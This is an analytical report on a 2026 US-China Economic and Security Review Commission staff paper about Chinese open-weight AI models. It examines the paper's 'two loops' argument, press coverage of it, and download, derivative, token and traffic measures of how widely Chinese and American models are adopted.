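# The US-China Commission's 2026 Paper on Chinese Open AI Models: Its Claims and the Evidence

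## The commission's paper and what it says

On 23 March 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, published *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a research paper on China's "open" AI models, which anyone may download, run and alter. Most Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release open models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The paper argues that China leads the world in open models despite US restrictions on its access to advanced chips, and that this lead and China's manufacturing industry strengthen each other.

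The loops in the title are two feedback cycles. In the first, cheap open models attract users, who adapt and improve them, and the better models attract more users. In the second, factories, logistics networks and robots use AI, which produces data that make the next models better at industrial tasks. According to Luong, American export controls on chips mainly affect the first loop and hardly affect the second. Washington has tightened those controls repeatedly since 2022, but if Luong is right, tightening them again would leave a good part of the competition unaffected.

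### The commission and its staff

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security. Under its *Charter*, the commission has 12 members. The party leaders in the House and the Senate choose three each, for terms of about two years, and members must have expertise in national security and US-China relations. The commission can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and request information from any federal agency, including the Defense Department and the CIA. It must send Congress a report with recommendations by 1 December each year. It cannot issue regulations, block sales or impose fines, and Congress and the president can ignore its advice.

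The law also requires the annual report to discuss, among other topics, whether American export controls towards China are adequate, so an analyst who looks for gaps in the chip controls is doing what Congress asked. *Two Loops* is written with threats in mind, as that mandate would suggest, but Luong also reports a fair amount of contrary evidence.

The paper is formally a staff document, not the commission's own verdict. Luong is a senior policy analyst on the commission's staff, who prepared the paper at the commission's request to support its deliberations. It ends with a disclaimer that publication "does not necessarily imply an endorsement" by the commission, any commissioner or the other professional staff. Luong lists matters that Congress "could consider" but makes no formal recommendations. The commission gave its formal advice for the year in its annual report, published on 18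 November 2026.

In practice the commission has associated itself closely with the paper. Its vice chair, Michael Kuiken, gave an interview for Laurie Chen's Reuters story of 23 March, *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead, US advisory body warns* (2026). Kuiken spoke of "a bit of a deployment gap" between the two countries in AI for robots and other machines, and said it was already compounding. Three months later, in the press release for its *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026), the commission listed *Two Loops* among its own work on Chinese technology. It also repeated, without crediting the staff, Luong's point that the two countries hold "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won".

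### What "open" means: the case of Composer 2

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists largely of numbers called weights. The model learns them in training, and they determine how it turns input into output, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight. Outsiders can use and change them but cannot recreate them from scratch, because the developers withhold the training data. Luong acknowledges that this is true of most of the models the paper calls "open". A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, stays on its developer's machines, and customers use it through the developer's product or through a paid connection for software.

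The clearest example of what a company does with open weights became public a few days before the staff paper came out. In March 2026, Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from a base model, a general model that others adapt to their own purposes. They tested how well candidates predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how efficiently they ran, and chose Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing.

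Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers count and price a model's input and output in tokens. Engineers call a design that uses only a small part of the weights at a time a mixture of experts, and it saves computing.

Cursor then changed the weights in several stages. It first continued the general training on a large body of text, mostly code, in stretches of about 32,000 tokens and later 256,000, so that the model could work with more of a large program at once. It then briefly fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produced several solutions to each programming problem in a copy of Cursor's working environment, and Cursor adjusted the weights towards the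 solutions that scored well. The resulting model, Composer 2, is a derivative, a model made by adapting, merging or compressing another. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, against 44.2 for the previous Composer and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

Cursor announced Composer 2 without naming the Chinese model it was built on. After reports of the connection spread, Moonshot congratulated Cursor on 20 March and wrote, "We are proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" (quoted in Willison 2026). Moonshot added that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under a commercial partnership. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, estimated that a quarter of the pretraining in Composer 2 came from the base model and that Cursor had done the rest.

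Customers of such a product may not know where it came from. Cursor sells the successor, Composer 2.5, through its own code editor for $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Customers buy it the same way they would buy a closed model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of an investigation into Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the three companies had used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The committees warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin.

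Public figures on open models therefore come from the few services that can track their use. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open models, publishes download numbers and lists the derivatives that users upload. OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes the number of tokens each model handles. A model like Composer 2, which was adapted at a hosting company and sold inside a product, may not appear in Hugging Face's list of derivatives.

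### Luong's argument, step by step

Luong begins with two national strategies. American frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models at a given time, pursue scale through more chips, more data and larger models, and use secrecy to protect the investment. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and steady government support, and they have organised themselves around open release and rapid use across the economy. Luong calls it "an open question" whether they chose this path or had no better one. The answer matters for policy. If Chinese companies publish their weights mainly because they lack the chips to win any other way, they might stop once they have enough.

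The first step of the argument is that Chinese models spread because they are open and cheap. A company usually pays no licence fee for an open model and can modify it freely. Paid access is also cheap. At the start of February 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the testing company Artificial Analysis gave both the same overall score. Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese consumers being less willing to pay for software, and adds that Beijing subsidises customers' use of models. As a sign of how widely the models have spread, Luong cites the more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face.

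Luong then claims that adoption speeds up improvement, which completes the first loop, and describes several ways this could happen. Laboratories can refine each other's base models and skip the most expensive part of training, as DeepSeek did when it built a reasoning model on top of Qwen. Firms can adapt a good base model to a narrow job. For example, the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025 was a small one for describing videos, which TikTok's owner ByteDance had fine-tuned from a Qwen model. Newcomers can use the attention from a popular free model to hire engineers and raise money. Luong's example is MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

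These cases are better evidence that Chinese models are spreading than that a feedback loop exists. Counts of downloads and derivatives show that large numbers of people use and modify the models, but not that their changes are incorporated into the next version of Qwen or Kimi. A company that runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send anything back to the developer. DeepSeek's use of Qwen does show one Chinese laboratory gaining from another's work, though the evidence that the result beat OpenAI's o1-mini is DeepSeek's own claim. Companies outside China also gain, as Cursor did when it got a better product from the same Kimi weights that were available to any Chinese competitor. Luong does discuss American companies that build on Chinese models, but treats this as a dependency for the United States and says little about what the companies gain.

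In the third step, the models spread into the physical economy, where manufacturers, logistics firms and robot makers use cheap open models in their daily operations and generate data that nobody can collect from the internet. Small models connect the two loops. Luong argues that a system that checks parts on a production line needs only a small model fine-tuned on images from that line, not a frontier model, and that open base models are a quick way to make one. This argument relies on a position paper by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, who expect small models to do most of the routine work in AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. Luong also reports a serious obstacle. Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, has called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered".

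US controls restrict the advanced chips that laboratories use to train frontier models. They do little to stop a factory from fine-tuning a small model on modest hardware, so Luong concludes that the controls could leave "the more durable source of advantage unaddressed".

Even in the first loop, the chip controls affect only the training of strong base models. They do not stop anyone from downloading a model, adapting it and sharing the result. The second loop also takes its base models from the first, so if a chip shortage held back the next Qwen, Chinese factories would have a weaker model to start from, unless the one they already have is good enough. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether small models are good enough for industry. Luong treats that as a condition in the key passage ("If the center of gravity in AI value creation shifts...") but as settled elsewhere, for instance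 in saying that the two loops "give China's AI strategy its compounding force".

Along the same lines, Luong suggests that Congress could direct federal standards bodies to work on how AI systems connect and how to evaluate them, before Chinese models become developers' default starting point. Congress might also consider transparency or reciprocity rules for models on American platforms, since Chinese developers benefit from feedback from around the world while Chinese law restricts the data that leave the country. It could also extend the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, to cover manufacturing and logistics.

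### The version in the press

Most people who heard of the paper probably learned of it from Reuters, whose story states several points more strongly than the paper does. Chen wrote that Chinese models "now dominate worldwide usage rankings on platforms like HuggingFace and OpenRouter". Chen does not attribute this claim to the commission, but it appears in the second paragraph of a story about the commission's findings, so readers will easily mistake it for one of them.

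Luong makes a narrower claim, that "China dominates the global open ecosystem." This excludes closed models, including the best-known American ones, which in Luong's judgement "remain slightly ahead" of Chinese open models by most measures. Luong supports the claim mainly with counts of downloads and derivatives from Hugging Face, but a model can be downloaded without being used. The argument doesn't draw on OpenRouter, which does measure a kind of use. The paper cites OpenRouter only in endnote 132, for a sentence in an appendix about why Chinese and American token totals are hard to compare.

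There are other differences in the same direction. Reuters quoted the advisory body as saying "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", but the phrase is not in the paper, where Luong writes that open models and manufacturing are "mutually reinforcing". Chen cited "some estimates" that around 80% of US AI startups use Chinese open models. Luong had traced the figure to a single partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and called it rough. On robots and other physical AI, China "may be better positioned" to benefit in the body of the story, but is already "best positioned" in the summary points at the top.

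The claim became stronger again when others republished the story. One version, Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026), claimed in its sub-headline that the advisory body had found Chinese models "more popular globally than models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Luong reports nearly the reverse. In the web-traffic figures the paper uses for December 2025, American products led among chatbots, coding assistants, search engines, and tools for making images and video, and ChatGPT had more than twelve times as many visits as DeepSeek. A Chinese product led only among AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

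### Replies from China and from companies

Neither the Chinese government nor the companies that Luong discusses appear to have answered the paper in public, and Chen's story includes no comment from them. The closest thing to an official response came three days later, when a reporter at a regular press conference asked foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about a different report, from the Boao Forum for Asia, on the eastward shift of AI development. Lin called AI "the common asset of humanity" and later added that "China encourages open source to make AI more accessible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026* (2026). Lin presented openness as a contribution to the world and did not mention competitive advantage.

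On the day the paper came out, Roland Busch, the chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, said there were "no disadvantages" to using Chinese open models to train Siemens's own models for industrial automation. He cited their low cost and how easy they are to adapt. His remark supports Luong's point about the models' appeal, but it also complicates the paper's account of the second loop, because a German manufacturer is using Chinese models in industry.

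Beijing did respond directly to a later, sharper American charge. In July 2026 US officials accused Moonshot of building its new model, Kimi K3, by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation outright and argued that companies in both countries commonly use the technique, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

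## How the lead in open models is counted

China does not lead on every count behind Luong's claim that it dominates the open ecosystem. Developers download and adapt Chinese open models more often than American ones, and send them more text through OpenRouter. But American organisations have released more open models, and the leading American company earns far more on OpenRouter than its share of the traffic would suggest.

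### Models released

Luong takes the number of open models in each country from a database kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. Between 2022 and 2025 the Chinese total rose from 32 to 337 and the American total from 213 to 622. Luong emphasises the growth rates, which were more than tenfold in China and less than threefold in the United States. But these are running totals, and the United States added 409 models while China added 305, so the American lead in total models grew from 181 to 285.

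China's State Council Information Office gave a much higher figure in July 2025, when it claimed that China had overtaken the United States with 1,509 open releases. A likely explanation for the gap, given in a footnote to the staff paper, is that some trackers count every fine-tuned variant as a separate model, and Chinese developers have fine-tuned a great many Western open models. A count of only original models gives a much smaller Chinese total.

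Neither total is a good measure of influence, because most open models have few users. Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that about half of the models on its site had fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models accounted for almost half of all downloads. The Chinese search company Baidu published nothing there in 2024 and more than 100 models in 2025. Those models increase a count of releases whether or not anyone runs them.

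### Downloads from Hugging Face

Luong puts more weight on downloads. Commission staff listed the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face between 8 November and 8 December 2025, and seven of them were Chinese. The Qwen model behind ByteDance's top-ranked video model came fifth. The notes to the list define large-scale models as those with more than three billion weights, which suggests that the staff left out smaller ones. If so, they left out most of what people download. Models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads among models that declare their size, according to Hugging Face data from summer 2026 cited by theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm.

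*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives a longer series. ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models, a project that argues for more investment in American open models, so Lambert and Brand have some interest in drawing attention to a Chinese lead. They do publish their method and their list of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. The list excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar tasks. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, so a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek has retrained counts as Chinese.

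By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion (56%), American models 723 million (35%) and European models 163 million (8%). Chinese models had passed American ones at the end of July 2025, the crossover that Luong cites.

The counting method changed at almost exactly that point. Hugging Face supplied the data up to 10 July 2025, and Lambert and Brand removed abnormal daily spikes from them. From August 2025 they collected the counts themselves and did not filter them. In the unfiltered data, the Chinese lead grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million. The lead is probably real, since American models also benefited from the looser counting. But the many small Qwen models are the kind that attract automated downloads, so the filter might have cut the Chinese total more than the American one.

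Alibaba also accounts for most of the Chinese lead. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, or 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama family (476 million), even though Meta had released few new models in the previous year.

Other counts from the same website give China quite different shares:

| Source | What the count covers | China | United States |
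|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| The Decoder | Downloads in 2025 within a year of each model's creation | 44% | 28% |
| Hugging Face | All models, year to spring 2026 | 41% | not given |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Models created August 2024 to August 2025, duplicates removed | 17% | 16% |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which used a public dashboard. The last row comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), in which Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, who built the dashboard, used better data. They had access to Hugging Face's internal records, in which the company counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching outdated models that nobody uses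 any more. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' models.

On that stricter count, the Chinese lead over the United States shrinks to just over one percentage point. Unaffiliated individuals (34%) and international or online groups (24%) have larger shares than either country. DeepSeek (9.6%) is well ahead of Qwen (4.6%), whereas Lambert and Brand put Qwen ahead.

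However, the strict count probably understates China's share. If someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from an online community's account, the download is counted under the community, not Alibaba, in the table in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. One such account, lmstudio-community, has 16.4% of the downloads. The rows also cover different periods, so duplicates do not explain the whole drop from 44% to 17%. The Chinese lead appears in every row that allows a comparison, but its size depends heavily on the source of the count.

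Companies' own totals need the same caution. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face's mid-year report, published a day earlier, gave a figure of 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Hugging Face's figures exclude ModelScope, Alibaba's own download site, but Qwen ranks first by either total.

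### Automated downloads and small models

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files. In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, Lambert called the download count "a very noisy metric" but the best available. Much of the noise comes from software testing. Many companies test their code automatically each time a programmer changes it, and a test may download a fresh copy of a small model to check that the program still runs. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloads an old model called OPT-125M as part of its tests, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

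Download counts can greatly understate serious use. A company that downloads a model once, stores it on its own machines and serves a million customers with it adds one download to the total. The counts therefore favour small models, which are easy to download and convenient for tests, over large ones that run in data centres.

Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In May 2026, a Qwen model with 2 billion weights had 207 million downloads, while DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, had 25 million and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 12 million. Hugging Face found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The average rose much more because a minority of users download very large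 models.

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric. They sort models into seven size classes and compare each with the tenth most downloaded model of its class at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-placed model in size class b had after the same number of days. A score above 1 means the model has had more downloads than the tenth-placed model had by that point. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, had about 166,000 downloads after a week, compared with 24,000 for the tenth-placed model in its class, so it scored almost 7. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place rather than the average because a single hit can pull the average far above what most models achieve.

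American models do much better on this measure. OpenAI's largest open model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. Some Chinese models also did well. Z.ai's GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, and Kimi K2.5 climbed from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after three months. But DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 stayed below 1, and MiniMax M2.1 started at 4.2 and fell to 0.8 within three months.

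High scores are easier to get in a size class with little competition. In the class between 100 and 250 billion weights, GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads in May 2026, while the runner-up, a much older French model, had 6.1 million. The metric shows that developers quickly adopt a good American open model when there is one, but not that American models have caught up overall, since the newer American developers together had about 56 million downloads, against Qwen's 942 million.

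### Derivatives

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence that developers are building on a model. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, a little higher than Luong's count, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By the summer, the narrower count had risen to 151,448, according to Constellation Research, which quotes Hugging Face's mid-year report. That was 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, while Google's models had 82,506. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen was over 300,000.

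Many of these derivatives make only small changes to the original model. The staff paper's definition includes quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. A quantised copy of Qwen is easier to use but has no new abilities. The third-largest source of derivatives in the mid-year report is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised models and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

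Lambert and Brand apply a stricter test. They identify derivatives by the label in which uploaders name the model they started from, and exclude those with five downloads or fewer and copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. By this method, the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%, mainly because developers stopped building on the French company Mistral's early models.

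Alibaba accounts for nearly all of the Chinese share here too, with 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. It released its Qwen3.5 models that month, which may partly explain the 70%. Lambert and Brand write that from May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen had a slowly growing share of 40% or more, while Meta and Google each kept about 10%. Even a steady 40% would put Qwen far ahead of any rival.

### Rankings by human preference

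Visitors to the website Arena, formerly LMArena, ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Luong reports that by October 2025, models from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the delivery company Meituan had overtaken Meta's on Arena.

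Lambert and Brand compared the ratings of each country's best open model over time, leaving out closed models. China's best passed the American one in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and China was still ahead in January 2026. Their chart keeps each country at its highest rating so far, so it cannot show a decline.

The Chinese lead in these ratings is much smaller than the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand argue that most people choose the best free model, so a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in use. That would also make the lead in downloads easier to lose. If an American company published a clearly better open model, many developers would have little reason to stay with Qwen, apart from the work they had already put into it.

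### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's token counts reflect actual use more closely than downloads do. They are now the evidence the press cites most often for a Chinese lead, but they are easy to misread.

Lambert and Brand used OpenRouter's data on the ten most-used open models in each month. Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by those ten rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. The calculation excludes closed models such as Claude and GPT, so these figures are not shares of all OpenRouter traffic. A developer's share also falls to zero when its models drop out of the top ten. Meta's fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

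Figures for all models vary more. In February 2026 the technology site Dataconomy ran the headline *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026). But Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, cites the American broadcaster CNBC for a Chinese share of 6 to 13% in the same month. The two figures are so far apart that they almost certainly have different denominators.

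The Chinese share of use on OpenRouter depends on whether it is measured among the most-used models or across all traffic. OpenRouter's customers used 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and handled 111.16 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and handled 19.21 trillion. The Chinese models therefore had 85% of the tokens among the top nine, almost six times as many as the American ones. Of all traffic, those six Chinese models had 53% and the three American models 9%. The published totals do not give the national origin of the models that handled the other 38%.

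Even if every one of those unattributed tokens had gone to an American model, the Chinese models would still have been ahead, by 53% to 47%. If they had all gone to Chinese models, the Chinese share would have been 91%. The truth lies somewhere in between, so the November figures do establish a Chinese majority on OpenRouter. Earlier weeks are less clear:

| Week ending (2026) | All tokens (trillions) | Chinese models | American models | Not attributed | Source |
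|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | 69.0 | 57% | 24% | 19% | DoNews |
| 23 August | 93.4 | 48% | 21% | 31% | DoNews |
| 13 September | 127 | 48% | 17% | 35% | Yicai Global |
| 11 October | 172 | 50% | 11% | 39% | Chu |
| 22 November | 210 | 53% | 9% | 38% | Yicai Global |

The August figures come from two editions of a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site DoNews, *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek暴涨570%登顶* (2026) and *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%* (2026). The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

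Part of the apparent collapse in the American share between August and November comes from a change in how many models the journalists counted. DoNews added up the 20 busiest models, and Yicai Global's November report only nine. The October figures can't be totals for all Chinese and American models, although Chu presents them that way. The supposed Chinese total is 86.7 trillion tokens, and the five leading Chinese models had 81.8 trillion of those. That would leave 4.9 trillion for every other Chinese model on the platform, about as much as the eighth-placed model had alone. The October figures look like another sum of the top nine. Such a sum leaves out models just below the cut-off, even when an American or Chinese company has several of them.

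Chu also writes that models "worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens in that October week, but OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data leave out what customers buy directly from a model's developer or through a cloud company, what companies run on their own machines, and everything people type into apps such as ChatGPT. A large firm that has settled on one American model has little need for a service whose main attraction is switching between many. *Economies of Open Intelligence* considered OpenRouter's data but rejected them because the user base is limited and the figures are skewed towards models that developers cannot get directly elsewhere.

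OpenRouter's customers change models quickly, particularly when one is free. In August an anonymous developer put a model called Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, free for a limited time. It handled 11.6 trillion tokens in three days and tied for first place for the week, according to DoNews. It accounted for nearly 60% of that week's growth in traffic. The Chinese share of the top 20 fell from 68.1% to 58.6%, although many developers suspected that a Chinese company had made Ox Alpha. If they were right, the share was about 74%. In September another anonymous model, Space Bunny Alpha, reached third place with almost 14 trillion tokens in less than a week. China.org.cn's *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026) reported speculation that it came from MiniMax.

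Free offers don't explain the whole Chinese lead, which had lasted 30 weeks by late November. But the lead is recent, and OpenRouter is growing fast. A year earlier it handled 7.18 trillion tokens a week, and only one of its nine most-used models was Chinese.

### Spending on OpenRouter

Companies' shares of OpenRouter usage differ when measured by spending instead of tokens. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Those figures imply that customers paid, on average, about seven times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for all others. In April, CodeSOTA (2026) analysed a year of OpenRouter's rankings and warned that token counts understate the importance of companies whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more.

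A breakdown by task for November shows the same pattern. Writing and changing software was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter, with 16.2% of the total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of spending in that category, according to China.org.cn's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%.

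Spending is also a biased measure of use, because it understates the use of cheaper models. If a company moves a job from Claude to a Chinese model at a tenth of the price, the Chinese share of spending barely rises, even though the Chinese model now does the whole job. Token counts have the opposite bias, because people use cheap tokens more freely. Together, the two measures suggest that developers on OpenRouter give Chinese models most of the bulk work but still pay more for American models to do much of the work they consider difficult or important.

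### Which Chinese companies lead

Alibaba is far ahead of every other Chinese developer in downloads and derivatives on Hugging Face, but much less prominent on OpenRouter. In the week to 22 November, DeepSeek had the two most used models, with about 65 and 15.4 trillion tokens. Z.ai came third with 12.2 trillion and Tencent fourth with 10.2 trillion. The other two Chinese models in the top nine had about 8.3 trillion between them, so even if one of them came from Alibaba or Moonshot, it processed less than an eighth as many tokens as DeepSeek's leading model. Neither company had a model in the top five in October, when those models came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent, StepFun and Xiaomi.

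Moonshot has far fewer downloads than Alibaba and less traffic than DeepSeek. Its Kimi K3 ranked 12th on OpenRouter in early August. But Moonshot's second place in spending on software suggests that customers choose it for more valuable work, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

The contrast between Alibaba and DeepSeek has much to do with model size. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, and its small ones run on a laptop or a company's own server, where OpenRouter cannot track their use. DeepSeek is known for large models that most customers pay someone else to run. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track among models with more than 250 billion weights, the only size range in which Qwen does not have a clear lead.

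### What the measures establish together

Lambert and Brand argue that the flaws in download counts matter less than they seem to, because all the available data on use show the same trend. This is largely right when comparing countries. Hugging Face downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter's tokens come from different groups of users and have different weaknesses, but Chinese open models have led American ones on all three since the second half of 2025. China leads slightly even in the strictest download count. The positions of individual companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, differ from one measure to another.

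Luong's claim about the *open* ecosystem is therefore sound, though "dominates" is too strong for some of the download counts. The measures provide weaker support for Reuters's broader statement that Chinese models dominate usage rankings worldwide, because Hugging Face's data includes almost no closed models and OpenRouter's covers one group of developers. The totals also don't show how much of the demand comes from outside China. Hugging Face notes that people tend to use models from their own region, so part of the Chinese total may well come from users in China.

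The most important finding for the rest of Luong's argument may be how much depends on Alibaba. The second loop requires small models that factories can adapt and run cheaply, and Alibaba leads in these. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter provides little information about them. If Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its new small models, the existing ones would remain available, but no other Chinese developer has a following close to Qwen's among people who download and adapt such models.

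## How far the public and companies use Chinese models

Chinese models lead among developers but not among the general public. In August 2025, American services received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot websites. Chinese models are more common inside companies and laboratories. Several large American firms run them every day, and among scientific papers from early 2026 that rely on a single family of language models, just over a quarter use a Chinese one. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of companies that use Chinese models, and the best-known estimate, 80% of American start-ups, is almost certainly far too high.

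### Visits to chatbot websites

The 93% figure comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) counted visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services from 135 countries between April 2024 and August 2025. They used data from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices worldwide. They included services from major companies that had more than a million visits a month and a model among the top 100 on Hugging Face. They also checked services from other countries, which had only 0.15% of the traffic.

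Total visits rose from 2.4 billion to nearly 8.2 billion a month over the period. The Chinese share rose from 3% in December 2024 to 13% in February 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, and then fell to about 6% by August. Visits to American services kept growing, so DeepSeek seems to have mostly attracted extra visits rather than taken them from ChatGPT. Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that the American lead is not secure because users can switch easily. The fall in the Chinese share after February shows that many users also switch back or lose interest.

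The worldwide total includes visits from China, where Chinese services are strongest, so their share in the rest of the world was lower still.

Counts of website visits leave out a good deal of use. They exclude phone apps, though including these would probably not change the picture much, since by June 2025 people had installed DeepSeek about a tenth as often as ChatGPT and Gemini combined. They also exclude the paid connections that let other companies' software use a model, which brought in roughly 28% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 85% of Anthropic's. Finally, they exclude models that companies download and run themselves. Wang and Siler-Evans expect this last omission to understate the Chinese share, since anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek but nobody outside OpenAI can download the models behind ChatGPT. The 93% figure is therefore good evidence about people who open a chatbot in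 a browser, but weak evidence about businesses.

### The most popular AI products

A Chinese source gives much the same result. AICPB, a Chinese firm that ranks AI products by their traffic, has no obvious reason to flatter American companies. Luong used its figures for December 2025 to compare the leading product from each country:

| Type of product | Leading American product | Visits (millions) | Leading Chinese product | Visits (millions) |
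|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | ChatGPT | 5,700 | DeepSeek | 451 |
| Search engine | New Bing | 1,330 | Nano AI Super Search | 279 |
| Code assistant | GitHub Copilot | 304 | Baidu Comate | 1.9 |
| Video generator | Sora | 35 | Kling | 14 |
| Image generator | SeaArt | 26 | Jimeng | 12 |
| Agent | Genspark | 13.5 | Nano AI | 189 |

DeepSeek received about 7% of the combined visits to DeepSeek and ChatGPT, close to RAND's figure for all Chinese services four months earlier. The gap is far narrower for image and video services, where the leading American service had two to three times as many visits as the leading Chinese one.

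The table sorts products by the home country of the company that sells them, not by the model they run on. Cursor would count as American even when a customer uses Composer 2, which Anysphere built on Moonshot's Kimi. Some companies are also hard to assign to one country. Genspark has its headquarters in the United States, but its founders include two former Baidu executives. Manus, the third most visited agent, started in China with money from Tencent, moved to Singapore, and agreed in December 2025 to a takeover by Meta.

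Luong suggests that Chinese products trail because business customers may prefer American models for political and security reasons. That might explain some corporate decisions, but it hardly explains ChatGPT's popularity with the public. A more likely reason is that most ChatGPT users would save nothing by switching. Chinese models cost software developers much less than American ones, but about 98% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. They also found that neither the languages a model supports nor the two governments' diplomacy explained which chatbots people use. They think American companies lead mainly because of an earlier start and better models.

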